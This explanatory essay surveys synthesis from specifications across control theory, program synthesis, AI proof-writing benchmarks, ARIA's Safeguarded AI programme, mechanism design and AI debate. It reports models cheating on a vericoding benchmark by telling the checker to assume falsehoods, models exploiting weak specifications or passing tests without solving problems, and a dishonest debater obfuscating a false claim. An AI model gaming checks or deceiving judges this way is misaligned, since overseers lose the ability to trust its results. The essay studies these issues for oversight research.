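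Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, report that the winning tool for LTL solved 93% of the problems in 2018, 94% in 2019, 98% in 2020 and 90% in 2021. The organisers had expanded the set from 346 problems to 942 by 2021, including larger versions of easy ones, so the fall that year does not mean that the tools became worse. Most specifications were still small, and the median one in 2021 had four input signals and three outputs.

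A synthesised circuit is supposed to be correct by construction, but the organisers still run a model checker on the circuits because synthesis tools may have bugs. This check also makes it possible to use methods that don't themselves guarantee correctness. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) tested how well language models do without help from other tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved only 229 of the 1,586 problems from the 2025 competition.

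Later in 2026, language models overtook the dedicated tools. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write either a circuit that meets the specification or an environment strategy that shows the specification is unrealisable. A model checker tested the answer, and if it was wrong, the language model tried again with the counterexample.

| Method | Solved, of 1,586 |
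|---|---|
| SemML, a dedicated tool | 1,295 |
| ltlsynt, a dedicated tool | 1,297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after two counterexamples | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after two counterexamples | 1,467 |

This is synthesis by search, but nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the model checker covers every allowed input. Without such a checker, there is no such guarantee. Schmitt and colleagues also asked the models for circuit templates that work for any number of clients, a problem that is undecidable in general. Both models found templates for 35 of 57 specifications before receiving any feedback, but the researchers could test these templates only at particular sizes.

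The researchers also tried starting from descriptions in ordinary English. Gemini produced a correct circuit for 31 of 57 descriptions, compared with up to 38 when it received the formal specification. The researchers could check the circuits against formal versions of the descriptions, but an engineer with only the English description would still need to find out whether any formula matches it.

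Jacobs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry had adopted model checking but not reactive synthesis or the academic tools for it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah attribute developers' reluctance largely to synthesised circuits that nobody can read. A developer who cannot follow the circuit has trouble noticing when it satisfies the formula in an unwanted way. These judgements predate the results with language models. Such models may make synthesis tools easier to use, but they do not by themselves make the circuits easier to understand.

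### Controlling a machine that already exists

Control engineers usually start with a machine, which they call the plant, and add a controller that restricts or corrects what it does. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control for plants whose behaviour consists of separate events. The controller, called a supervisor, observes the events and can disable some of them but not others.

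A coffee machine, for example, can grind beans, brew and pour, but without supervision it might brew before grinding. The supervisor cannot stop a customer from pressing the button, but it can disable brewing until the machine has ground some beans, and disable grinding once brewing starts. If the recipes are one grind and two brews, or two grinds and three brews, the supervisor leaves both possible until the machine's actions determine which it is making. It also has to keep the machine from getting stuck halfway through a cup. A supervisor that disabled everything would be safe but useless, so engineers look for one that disables only what it must.

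Many plants, such as aircraft and chemical reactors, change continuously. Engineers describe them with a model, usually a set of differential equations, and design the controller for that model. Suppose x measures how far a plant has drifted from where it should be, and u is the controller's push:

dx/dt = x + u.

With no push, any drift grows exponentially, so the plant is unstable. If the controller sets u = −2x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x and the drift dies away. If the motor delivers m times the intended push, the equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − 2m)x, which is stable only if m is greater than 1/2. A stability margin is the amount by which the plant can differ from its model before the controlled system becomes unstable. Here the system stays stable if the motor loses nearly half its strength or gains any amount.

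### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate optimal controllers for a large class of models. The LQG method assumes a linear model, a quadratic penalty on errors and control effort, and Gaussian noise. One part of the controller, a Kalman filter, estimates the state of the plant from noisy measurements. The other part computes the control input as though the estimate were exact. Together they achieve the lowest average penalty possible for any controller on the model.

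If the controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal design always tolerates a motor that loses up to half its strength or gains any amount, as in the example. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed that LQG controllers have no such guarantee.

Doyle's counterexample has two state variables:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + w and dx2/dt = x2 + u + w,

where w is a random disturbance. The sensor measures only x1, with noise, and the motor pushes only x2. Let q be the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and let σ be the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal controller then has two gains, f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the push and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter. If the motor delivers m times the intended push, the constant term in the equation that determines stability is

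1 − (m − 1)·f·d.

The system is stable only if this term is positive, so it becomes unstable when m exceeds 1 + 1/(f·d). With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and the system becomes unstable if the motor is slightly more than 1% too strong or about 7% too weak. Increasing q and σ can make the tolerated error arbitrarily small.

The controller is still optimal for the plant model used in the calculation. That calculation covered many random disturbances but only one plant, and the real plant was slightly different. Many LQG controllers do have good margins, but Doyle concluded that designers had to test the margins of each design, which meant solving an analysis problem after the synthesis problem.

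Robust control brings the model's errors into the specification. The designer chooses a set of plants around the model and looks for one controller that works for all of them. A common way to describe the set is

P = P0·(1 + W·Δ),

where P0 is the model, W gives the largest proportional error expected at each frequency, and Δ is an unknown, stable response of size at most 1. Let T be the response of the controlled system from the desired output to the actual one. If the controller stabilises P0, it stabilises the whole set as long as |W|·|T| is less than 1 at every frequency. In Doyle's example with gains of 10, |T| is 100 for constant signals, which explains why an error of 1% is enough to cause trouble.

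George Zames proposed in 1981 that designers minimise the worst case over all frequencies instead of an average, an approach known as H-infinity control. In 1989 Doyle and three colleagues published a practical method for calculating such controllers. As in Church's problem, the designer commits to a system before the environment's behaviour is fixed, and that behaviour now includes the plant's deviation from the model. The guarantee still covers only the set of possible plants the designer chose. If the set is too small, the real plant may lie outside it, and if it is too large, there may be no controller that works for every member.

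### Limits that no controller escapes

Some limits come from the plant itself. Gunter Stein, a control engineer, described them in "Respect the Unstable", a lecture he gave in 1989 and published in 2003. His main tool was a result that goes back to Hendrik Bode's work on amplifiers in the 1940s. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Below 1, feedback reduces the disturbance, and above 1, it makes the disturbance worse. For linear controllers whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

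∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π · (the sum of the plant's unstable growth rates),

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies.

For a stable plant with a stable controller, the total is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Stein compared this to digging a hole, where the dirt has to go somewhere. For an unstable plant, the total is positive, so the designer has to accept more amplification than reduction. A better design method can only change where the amplification occurs.

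In principle, the designer could spread the amplification thinly over a huge range of frequencies, but real motors and sensors respond only up to a certain speed, and models become unreliable at high frequencies. Stein's example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its instability grew at a rate of about 6 per second, so an uncorrected disturbance would double in roughly 0.12 seconds. The control system could act up to about 40 radians per second. If the amplification is spread evenly over that range, it must be e^(6π/40), or about 1.6, even if the controller doesn't reduce disturbances at any frequency. The designers wanted a phase margin, which measures how much delay the system tolerates, of 45 degrees, but could not reach it. Stein argued that the aircraft and its hardware made this impossible.

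Limits on a controller's force also restrict what it can stabilise. Suppose u in the earlier equation, dx/dt = x + u, must stay between -1 and 1. Once x exceeds 1, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. A controller can still hold x near zero, but none can bring it back from every starting point, so an unstable plant with real motors is at best stable within some region.

Stein used accidents to show what happens outside it. A prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter, which was designed to be unstable, crashed while landing in 1989 after the pilot's corrections and the control system produced growing oscillations. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators ran a reactor at low power, where extra steam raised the power, which in turn produced more steam. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, so they had little means of controlling it. The emergency rods took almost 20 seconds to go in fully,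 but the power surged within a few seconds.

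## Writing programs from specifications

A controller runs indefinitely, but most programs take an input, compute an output and stop. The summer-school lecture notes *Program Synthesis* (Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues, 2023) explain that synthesising such programs is appealing because the programmer writes only the specification, instead of also writing the program and proving that the two agree.

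### Formulas, examples and ordinary language

A programmer can write the specification as a logical formula, a list of examples or a description in ordinary language. A formula can cover every input, but it constrains only the properties it mentions. A formula for a sorting program might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in increasing order. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one meets this requirement, even though it might have to try up to about 2.4 billion billion orders to sort 20 numbers. To rule out such a program, the programmer has to think of adding a limit on running time.

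Examples of inputs and outputs are easier to write, but they do not specify the output for any other input. Mohan and colleagues point out that a synthesiser can satisfy a list of examples by storing the answers. To find a program that works on new inputs, it also needs a preference that the examples do not supply, such as one for short programs.

Ordinary language can describe anything, including what a company wants from an AI model (as in a constitution), but people can interpret the same description in different ways. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, studied CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems. Each has an English description and a human-written formal specification. The researchers had AI agents write their own formal specifications from the English. For 13 problems, the agent's specification and the human one were both reasonable readings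 of the English but were not equivalent. They most often differed on inputs at the edge of the allowed range.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Suppose a programmer wants a function f that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification has three requirements, which must hold for all x and y:

- f(x, y) ≥ x
- f(x, y) ≥ y
- f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y

The programmer allows the synthesiser to use x, y, addition, absolute values and conditionals. Armando Solar-Lezama, Seshia and three colleagues introduced counterexample-guided synthesis in 2006. In this method, a search program proposes a short candidate that meets the requirements on a list of inputs, which is empty at first. A verifier then looks for an input on which the candidate fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the search program tries again.

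| Candidate | Result from the verifier |
|---|---|
| x | Fails at x = 0, y = 1, because it returns 0, which is less than y |
| y | Fails at x = 1, y = 0, because it returns 0, which is less than x |
| x + y | Fails at x = 1, y = 1, because it returns 2, which is neither x nor y |
| if x ≥ y then x, else y | No counterexample exists |

The sum x + y reaches the verifier because it returns the right answer, 1, on both inputs then on the list. Once the verifier has added x = 1, y = 1 to the list, the conditional is the shortest candidate left. The verifier can prove it correct by considering two cases. If x ≥ y, the program returns x, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise it returns y, which is larger than x. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, although the search program used only three.

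Every round of this synthesis method therefore includes a verification problem. If the programmer had replaced the verifier with tests on the first two counterexamples, the loop would have stopped at x + y.

A perfect verifier cannot make up for a missing requirement. Suppose the programmer forgets to require that f equal x or y. The sum x + y still fails, for instance at x = 0, y = −1, but |x| + |y| is always at least as large as both numbers. The search program finds this expression first because it is shorter than the conditional. The expression returns 8 for 3 and 5, and the verifier correctly accepts it as meeting the specification.

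The method works because it divides a hard question in two. The search program looks through many candidate programs for one that works on just a few inputs, and the verifier then checks that candidate on all inputs. Schmitt and colleagues used the same kind of loop when they gave language models counterexamples from a model checker.

The search can still be slow. Mohan and colleagues note that the number of candidates almost always grows exponentially with the number of components, so practical tools rule out whole classes of programs at once. Programmers can also write most of the program and leave gaps for the synthesiser to fill, a technique called sketching. For example, if the programmer writes x · ?? and the result has to equal x + x for every x, the synthesiser only has to find the number 2.

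### Deductive synthesis and FlashFill

An older method, which Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger described in 1980, obtains the program from a proof. The synthesiser proves that every input has a suitable output, in a way that shows how to compute it. For instance, a proof that any two numbers have a maximum considers the cases x ≥ y and x < y, which become the two branches of a conditional in the program. Proofs by mathematical induction produce programs that call themselves on smaller inputs. Mohan and colleagues write that the method suffers because specifications are hard to write well and are often too broad or too narrow.

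FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, works from examples instead. Suppose a column contains full names and a user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". FlashFill looks for a text-processing program that produces this answer, then applies it to the rest of the column. The example fits both "take the last word" and "take everything after the first space", which give different results for "John von Neumann". If FlashFill chooses the wrong program, the user can correct an entry, which gives it another example.

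Mohan and colleagues call FlashFill the flagship success of programming by example. It succeeds with a very incomplete specification because the user acts as the verifier. People can usually tell whether a surname is right, and a mistake in a spreadsheet column is easy to undo.

### Language models that write proofs

Language models can write long programs from ordinary descriptions, but such descriptions give no way to prove the programs correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested models on a stricter task, writing a program from a formal specification along with a proof that a computer could check. They called this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from informal descriptions.

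The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are for Lean, 3,029 for Dafny and 2,334 for Verus. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both use automated solvers to complete much of the proof. Lean is a proof assistant, in which the model has to construct more of the proof itself.

After removing defective tasks, the researchers used about 6,900 for their main comparison. Models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after a failure.

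| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The researchers had to block several ways of cheating, such as telling the checker to assume something false, which would let it prove anything. They also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. These programs met their specifications, but the specifications did not describe the intended task.

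The Lean tasks included the 161 CLEVER problems, and in 2025 at least one model solved 8.1% of them. In 2026, when Sosso and colleagues gave AI agents better tools and more time, an agent using GPT-5.4 wrote programs and proved them correct for 105 of the 161, or 65%. It succeeded on 72 of the 78 problems in which the researchers found no defects.

Models still scored lower on harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides equivalent specifications of 77 classical algorithms for all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, while the best result in Lean was 11.7%, according to *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026).

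Li and Wang's benchmark, from November 2026, tests only verification. They translated 159 existing Rust programs into Lean and asked agents to prove them correct. With both models limited to 100 tool calls, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73% and the older Claude Opus 4.5 on 3.8%. Opus 5.5 also proved half of the 66 larger programs correct.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent. The unmet specifications tended to depend on facts about the whole repository, which the agents had to discover and prove before they could use them.

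The agents in this test could choose the program as well as the proof. In five cases, they swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. Ye and colleagues consider these replacements correct because they met every specification, but a user who needed a fast program might disagree. *P³* (2026) describes one way to find weak specifications, in which researchers change what a correct program does and discard any specification that the altered program still meets. This method can only detect weaknesses that the chosen changes expose.

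### An existing program as the specification

A working program can also serve as a specification for a new one. Mohan and colleagues describe compilers that take a slow program and search for a faster one with the same behaviour. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used this approach on a much larger scale to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. He writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and frequent memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before the program runs.

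Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. For the port, he had one of Anthropic's Claude models translate 1,448 files while keeping the structure and behaviour of the original. At least two other instances of Claude checked each piece of work for mistakes, and they saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the new program could run, Claude repeatedly ran Bun's tests and fixed whatever failed. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on both versions.

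The port took 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The new version passed the whole test suite, which made more than a million checks on each operating system. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, later found evidence that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was already using the new version.

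Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team then fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, while Rust leaves its similar-looking debug assertion out of the version built for users, along with any necessary work the code inside it does.

The method resembles counterexample-guided synthesis with tests instead of a verifier, so it could show agreement between the old and new programs only on the inputs the tests covered. The old program was also an imperfect specification, because Sumner wanted to keep its features but not its memory errors. Rust's compiler rules out some of these errors, but about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give its full guarantees. The team also ran the parts that read code and data files on 100 billion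 generated inputs, which led to about 15 further fixes.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Developers have no older, trusted version of an advanced AI system to copy, so anyone who wants a proof of safety has to write a new specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment.
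- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose an AI system proposes a controller for an electricity grid. The world model would describe the generators, power lines, changes in demand and possible faults. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout to one in a million per year. The verifier would check a proof that the controller stays within this limit. People would not have to understand how the AI system found the controller.

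A direct proof may be too hard to find if the controller is a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes training AI to find certificates, such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always decreases as a system approaches its target. The controller in the previous section gave dx/dt = −x, where x was the plant's drift. For this system, x² is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is −2x², which is negative whenever x is not zero. This takes one line to check, but finding a suitable function for a complicated system can be very difficult.

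Critics doubt that people can model the world well enough for such proofs to mean much. A proof applies only to the model, and Doyle's example showed that a controller optimal for its model could fail when the real plant differed from it by about 1%. An AI system that talks to millions of people is far harder to model, because its effects depend on what those people believe and do, and nobody has equations that predict this reliably.

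*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and use, and that where possible it should overestimate the range of possible events. Ammann adds that software could compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs, and a backup controller could take over if they differ. This is a good answer for an electricity grid, where engineers already have useful models and a limited set of actions to consider. For a general-purpose assistant, a model broad enough to include every relevant effect might rule out nearly every useful action. Robust control has the same difficulty when engineers choose too large a set of possible plants.

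Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm formally. A formula can limit a voltage or forbid a program from reading a file, but there is no agreed way to translate "do not manipulate people" into logic. Ammann suggests comparing the probability of a harmful outcome with its probability if the system did nothing. This gives a useful baseline, but someone still has to list the harmful outcomes. She also wants tools that help the people affected discuss their goals and decide which risks to accept. Such discussion could make the list more legitimate, but it would not make it complete.

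These replies support using the method for narrow-purpose systems, where people can state what must not happen, but they do not yet provide a way to specify the behaviour of a general-purpose AI system.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. According to Ammann, the programme's original aims, from early 2024, were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output. The programme planned to build modelling and verification tools, train specialised AI systems to use them, and apply both to physical systems such as electricity grids.

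In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that the programme would probably have found no applicant worth funding. ARIA decided instead to expand the tools so they could also verify software and computer hardware.

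Dalrymple also expected the tools to help AI companies train better models. A model can learn to pass tests without solving the underlying problem, but a proof has to cover every case. The later vericoding results support both his prediction that general-purpose models would become much better at writing proofs and his concern about tests, though a model can still exploit a weak specification.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the earlier projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that this was false. Ammann became director, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role.

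The new thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann writes that the programme moved £18 million from training AI to building tools because AI had progressed so quickly. She also thinks countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

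Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The difficulty was that each proof required a lot of human work, but language models can now do much of it.

The change also altered the programme's connection with alignment. The 2024 plan would have used guarantees to control what powerful AI could do. The new plan mainly uses AI to strengthen the software around it, though some projects concern ways to contain AI agents. ARIA made the change more because of the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement than because of any failed attempt to verify a physical system, so the programme provides little evidence about whether the original method would have worked.

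### Trust in specifications and assumptions

Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People still have to trust that the specification describes what they want and that the assumptions hold, but they no longer have to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof, because a small, well-tested program checks the proof.

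This helps if the specification is easier to review than the program. In *AutoSpec*, the average program has 171 lines of Rust and the average specification has 87 lines of Lean, so a reviewer has less to read but still a substantial amount. The reviewer also has to understand how the program was modelled. Li and Wang replaced the computer's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact numbers and often ignored limits on the size of integers. Their proofs therefore show that an idealised version of each program is correct, but the real one might still give a wrong answer because of rounding or overflow.

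Specifications for small programs are often wrong too. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, and its creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the writer expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean, such as by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Automated checks could catch many of these mistakes. Most of the others came from misunderstanding the English description.

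Attempting a proof exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. If a specification is impossible to meet, the agent gets stuck and may discover why. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program could meet a specification, which revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. But if a specification requires too little, the proof succeeds. In Sosso and colleagues' study, Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. The researchers found most of the errors by comparing each specification with one that an agent had written independently.

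AI can help people review specifications as well as write programs that meet them, and ARIA is funding tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI agents are. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, but no comparable program can check an agent's claim that a specification covers everything people care about.

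## Designing rules for agents with their own aims

Controllers and programs have no interests of their own, but many systems depend on people or companies that do. The seller in an auction, for example, can choose the bidding rules but not what the bidders want. Economists call choosing such rules mechanism design. It is a kind of synthesis, because the designer starts with a desired result and looks for rules that will produce it. The designer in reactive synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, whereas the agents in mechanism design do whatever serves them best, which may help or hinder the designer.

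### Mechanisms and honest reports

Each agent i has a type, θi, which is private information about what the agent wants, such as the most a bidder would pay for a painting. The specification is a social choice function, f, which gives the outcome the designer wants for every combination of types. A mechanism consists of the actions open to each agent, such as the bids a bidder may submit, and a rule that turns those actions into an outcome.

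An action is dominant for an agent if no other action would serve that agent better, whatever the other agents do. A mechanism implements f in dominant strategies if every agent has a dominant action for each possible type, and these actions always lead to the outcome f(θ1, …, θn). The designer then doesn't need to know any agent's type, or what the agents believe about each other.

A designer could try any number of mechanisms, but by the revelation principle, only the direct mechanism needs checking, in which agents just report their types. Suppose some other mechanism implements f, and let si(θi) be the dominant action in it for agent i with type θi. The designer can replace it with a direct mechanism in which a computer takes the action si for each agent, based on the type the agent reports. If an agent with type θi could gain by reporting a false type, θi′, it could also have gained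 in the original mechanism by choosing si(θi′) instead of si(θi), which is impossible because si(θi) was dominant. Honest reporting is therefore dominant in the direct mechanism, so the direct mechanism also implements f.

The revelation principle reduces a synthesis problem to a verification problem. A designer who wants to know whether any mechanism implements f in dominant strategies only has to check whether someone could gain by lying when f itself is the rule.

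### A second-price auction

Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most, and three bidders value it at 10, 7 and 4. In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

| Bidder's value | Result of an honest bid | Effect of a different bid |
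|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wins, pays 7, gains 3 | Above 7, nothing changes; below 7, the bidder loses the painting and the gain |
| 7 | Loses, pays nothing | Above 10, the bidder wins but pays 10, a loss of 3; below 10, the bidder still loses |
| 4 | Loses, pays nothing | Above 10, the bidder wins but pays 10, a loss of 6; below 10, the bidder still loses |

The same reasoning works for any values. A bid affects only whether the bidder wins, because the highest rival bid sets the price. Bidders want to win exactly when that price is below their own value, and an honest bid achieves this whatever the rivals do. If the winner had to pay their own bid, the first bidder would want to bid just over 7 and would have to guess the others' bids.

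This proof only covers a bidder who acts alone. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the first pays 4 instead of 7, and the two can share the 3 they save.

### Specifications that no rules can meet

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no mechanism of this kind can meet certain specifications. Suppose voters can rank three or more options in any order, and every option wins for some combination of votes. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem states that honest voting is then always a dominant strategy only under a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite wins every time.

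For example, suppose seven people vote, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to A. Three people vote for A and three for B. The last voter likes C best and A least. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins, but a vote for B makes B win. The theorem shows that every other non-dictatorial rule has a similar weakness.

This result doesn't apply to a second-price auction because bidders' preferences are restricted. Each bidder wants to pay less and doesn't care which rival wins. The result also doesn't apply to majority voting between two options. As with the voltage divider, whether a specification is realisable depends on what the designer may assume.

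### Matching doctors to hospitals

The best-documented case of mechanism design in practice is the system that assigns new American doctors to their first hospital jobs, called residencies. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) describes how Roth redesigned it. By the 1940s, hospitals were competing so hard for medical students that they hired them two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. In the early 1950s, the profession set up a central clearinghouse, in which students ranked the jobs, hospitals ranked the students, and an algorithm matched them.

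In the version where students apply, each student first applies to their favourite programme. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and the programmes again keep the best of everyone who has applied so far. The process stops when there are no more applications.

The resulting match is stable, meaning no student and programme would both prefer each other to what they have. If a student would rather be at another programme, that programme has already turned the student down for people it ranks higher. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the students but not for the programmes. Roth proved that no algorithm can always produce a stable match and also make honesty dominant for everyone.

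In an unstable match, some people can do better by making a private deal, so stability should help a clearinghouse survive. British regional markets for new doctors gave some evidence of this. Both stable clearinghouses survived, while four of the six unstable ones failed. But the regions differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth compared two of the algorithms in a laboratory. Groups of 12 people played hospitals and job-seekers, and lost money if they matched early. After some practice, early matching declined among groups using Edinburgh's stable algorithm but not among those using Newcastle's unstable one.

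The real American market did not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, because up to about 1,000 of its more than 20,000 applicants a year were in couples who wanted two jobs near each other. If one partner loses a place, the other may have to withdraw too, and the hospital they withdraw from may then regret having rejected someone else. With couples in the market, a stable match may not exist, and honest ranking is no longer certain to be best for students.

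To find out how much this mattered, Roth ran his new procedure on the preferences that applicants had submitted in five earlier years. It always reached a stable match. Whether students or hospitals did the applying affected only about 20 people a year, and only about one applicant in a thousand could have gained by submitting a different list. The submitted lists might have been dishonest, so he and Elliott Peranson also simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. In these simulations, opportunities to gain by lying became rare as the market grew, provided that each applicant listed only a few programmes.

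The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm for its 1998 match. Roth concluded that the simple theory had been a surprisingly good guide but lacked "a sense of magnitudes". It could show that a problem might occur, but not how often or how badly.

Roth later worked on kidney exchanges, as Singh notes in *Alvin Roth On Matching Markets, Economic Engineering, & How Economics Has Changed*. In the simplest exchange, two patients each have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them, and they swap donors. Hospitals often carry out the operations at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out after their partner had received a kidney.

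### Selling radio spectrum

In 1993, the US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to auction radio spectrum licences, and the first sale was held in July 1994. Theory alone could not settle the design. Companies were unsure what a licence was worth, and many wanted licences for neighbouring areas that were more valuable together. Game theorists working for the bidders proposed selling all the licences at once, over many rounds, and keeping bidding open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Another rule reduced the number of licences a company could bid for later if it did not bid early, which stopped companies from waiting to see what others did.

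The designers also learned from mistakes abroad. When Australia sold satellite television licences, its rules gave the licence to the next-highest bid if the winner withdrew. Roth reports that a newcomer submitted the highest bid, the second-highest and several lower ones, then withdrew them one by one and bought two licences at a far lower price. The FCC therefore required bidders to pay a deposit, and any winner who withdrew had to pay the difference in price.

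New Zealand started selling spectrum through sealed-bid, second-price auctions in 1989. According to Roth, American officials concluded from these sales that such auctions were politically unwise, because critics could accuse a government of selling licences for less than it knew companies would pay. The sales may have been less of an economic failure than this suggests. Crandall (1998) found in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* that cellular licences there fetched prices very similar to American ones after adjusting for population. If companies bid honestly, a second-price auction gives the licence to the one that values it most, but specifying only that goal leaves out revenue, which taxpayers also care about.

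The American auctions raised many billions of dollars, but companies still found ways around the rules. Some used the last three digits of their bids to signal which licences they wanted, until the FCC limited bids to fixed steps in 1997. In another auction, the FCC let winners pay in instalments, and all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. Each time, the FCC could see what had gone wrong and change the rules for the next sale.

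### Debate between AI systems

Some alignment researchers hope to use incentives in a similar way for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about the answer to a question in front of a human judge. The developer rewards the system that the judge picks as the winner. In the intended equilibrium, honesty is the winning strategy because a liar's opponent can always expose the lie.

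*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has made a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, and the second objects to a single step, which depends on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

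Irving, Christiano and Amodei also gave the idea a mathematical basis. A full defence of an answer must include a reply to every possible objection, so it may be exponentially long. A debate follows one line of objections and replies, and the opponent chooses the line most likely to reveal a mistake. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE also contains the problem of checking a finite-state machine against an LTL formula. Another theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), concludes that the judge may need to inspect very little of the transcript, even for complex tasks.

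### Arguments that are too hard to refute

The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when that power is limited. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts in a way that prevents anyone from finding the false part.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. If the rules require the opponent to identify which of the 1,000 ranges contains a factor, they can do little better than guess and will usually lose.

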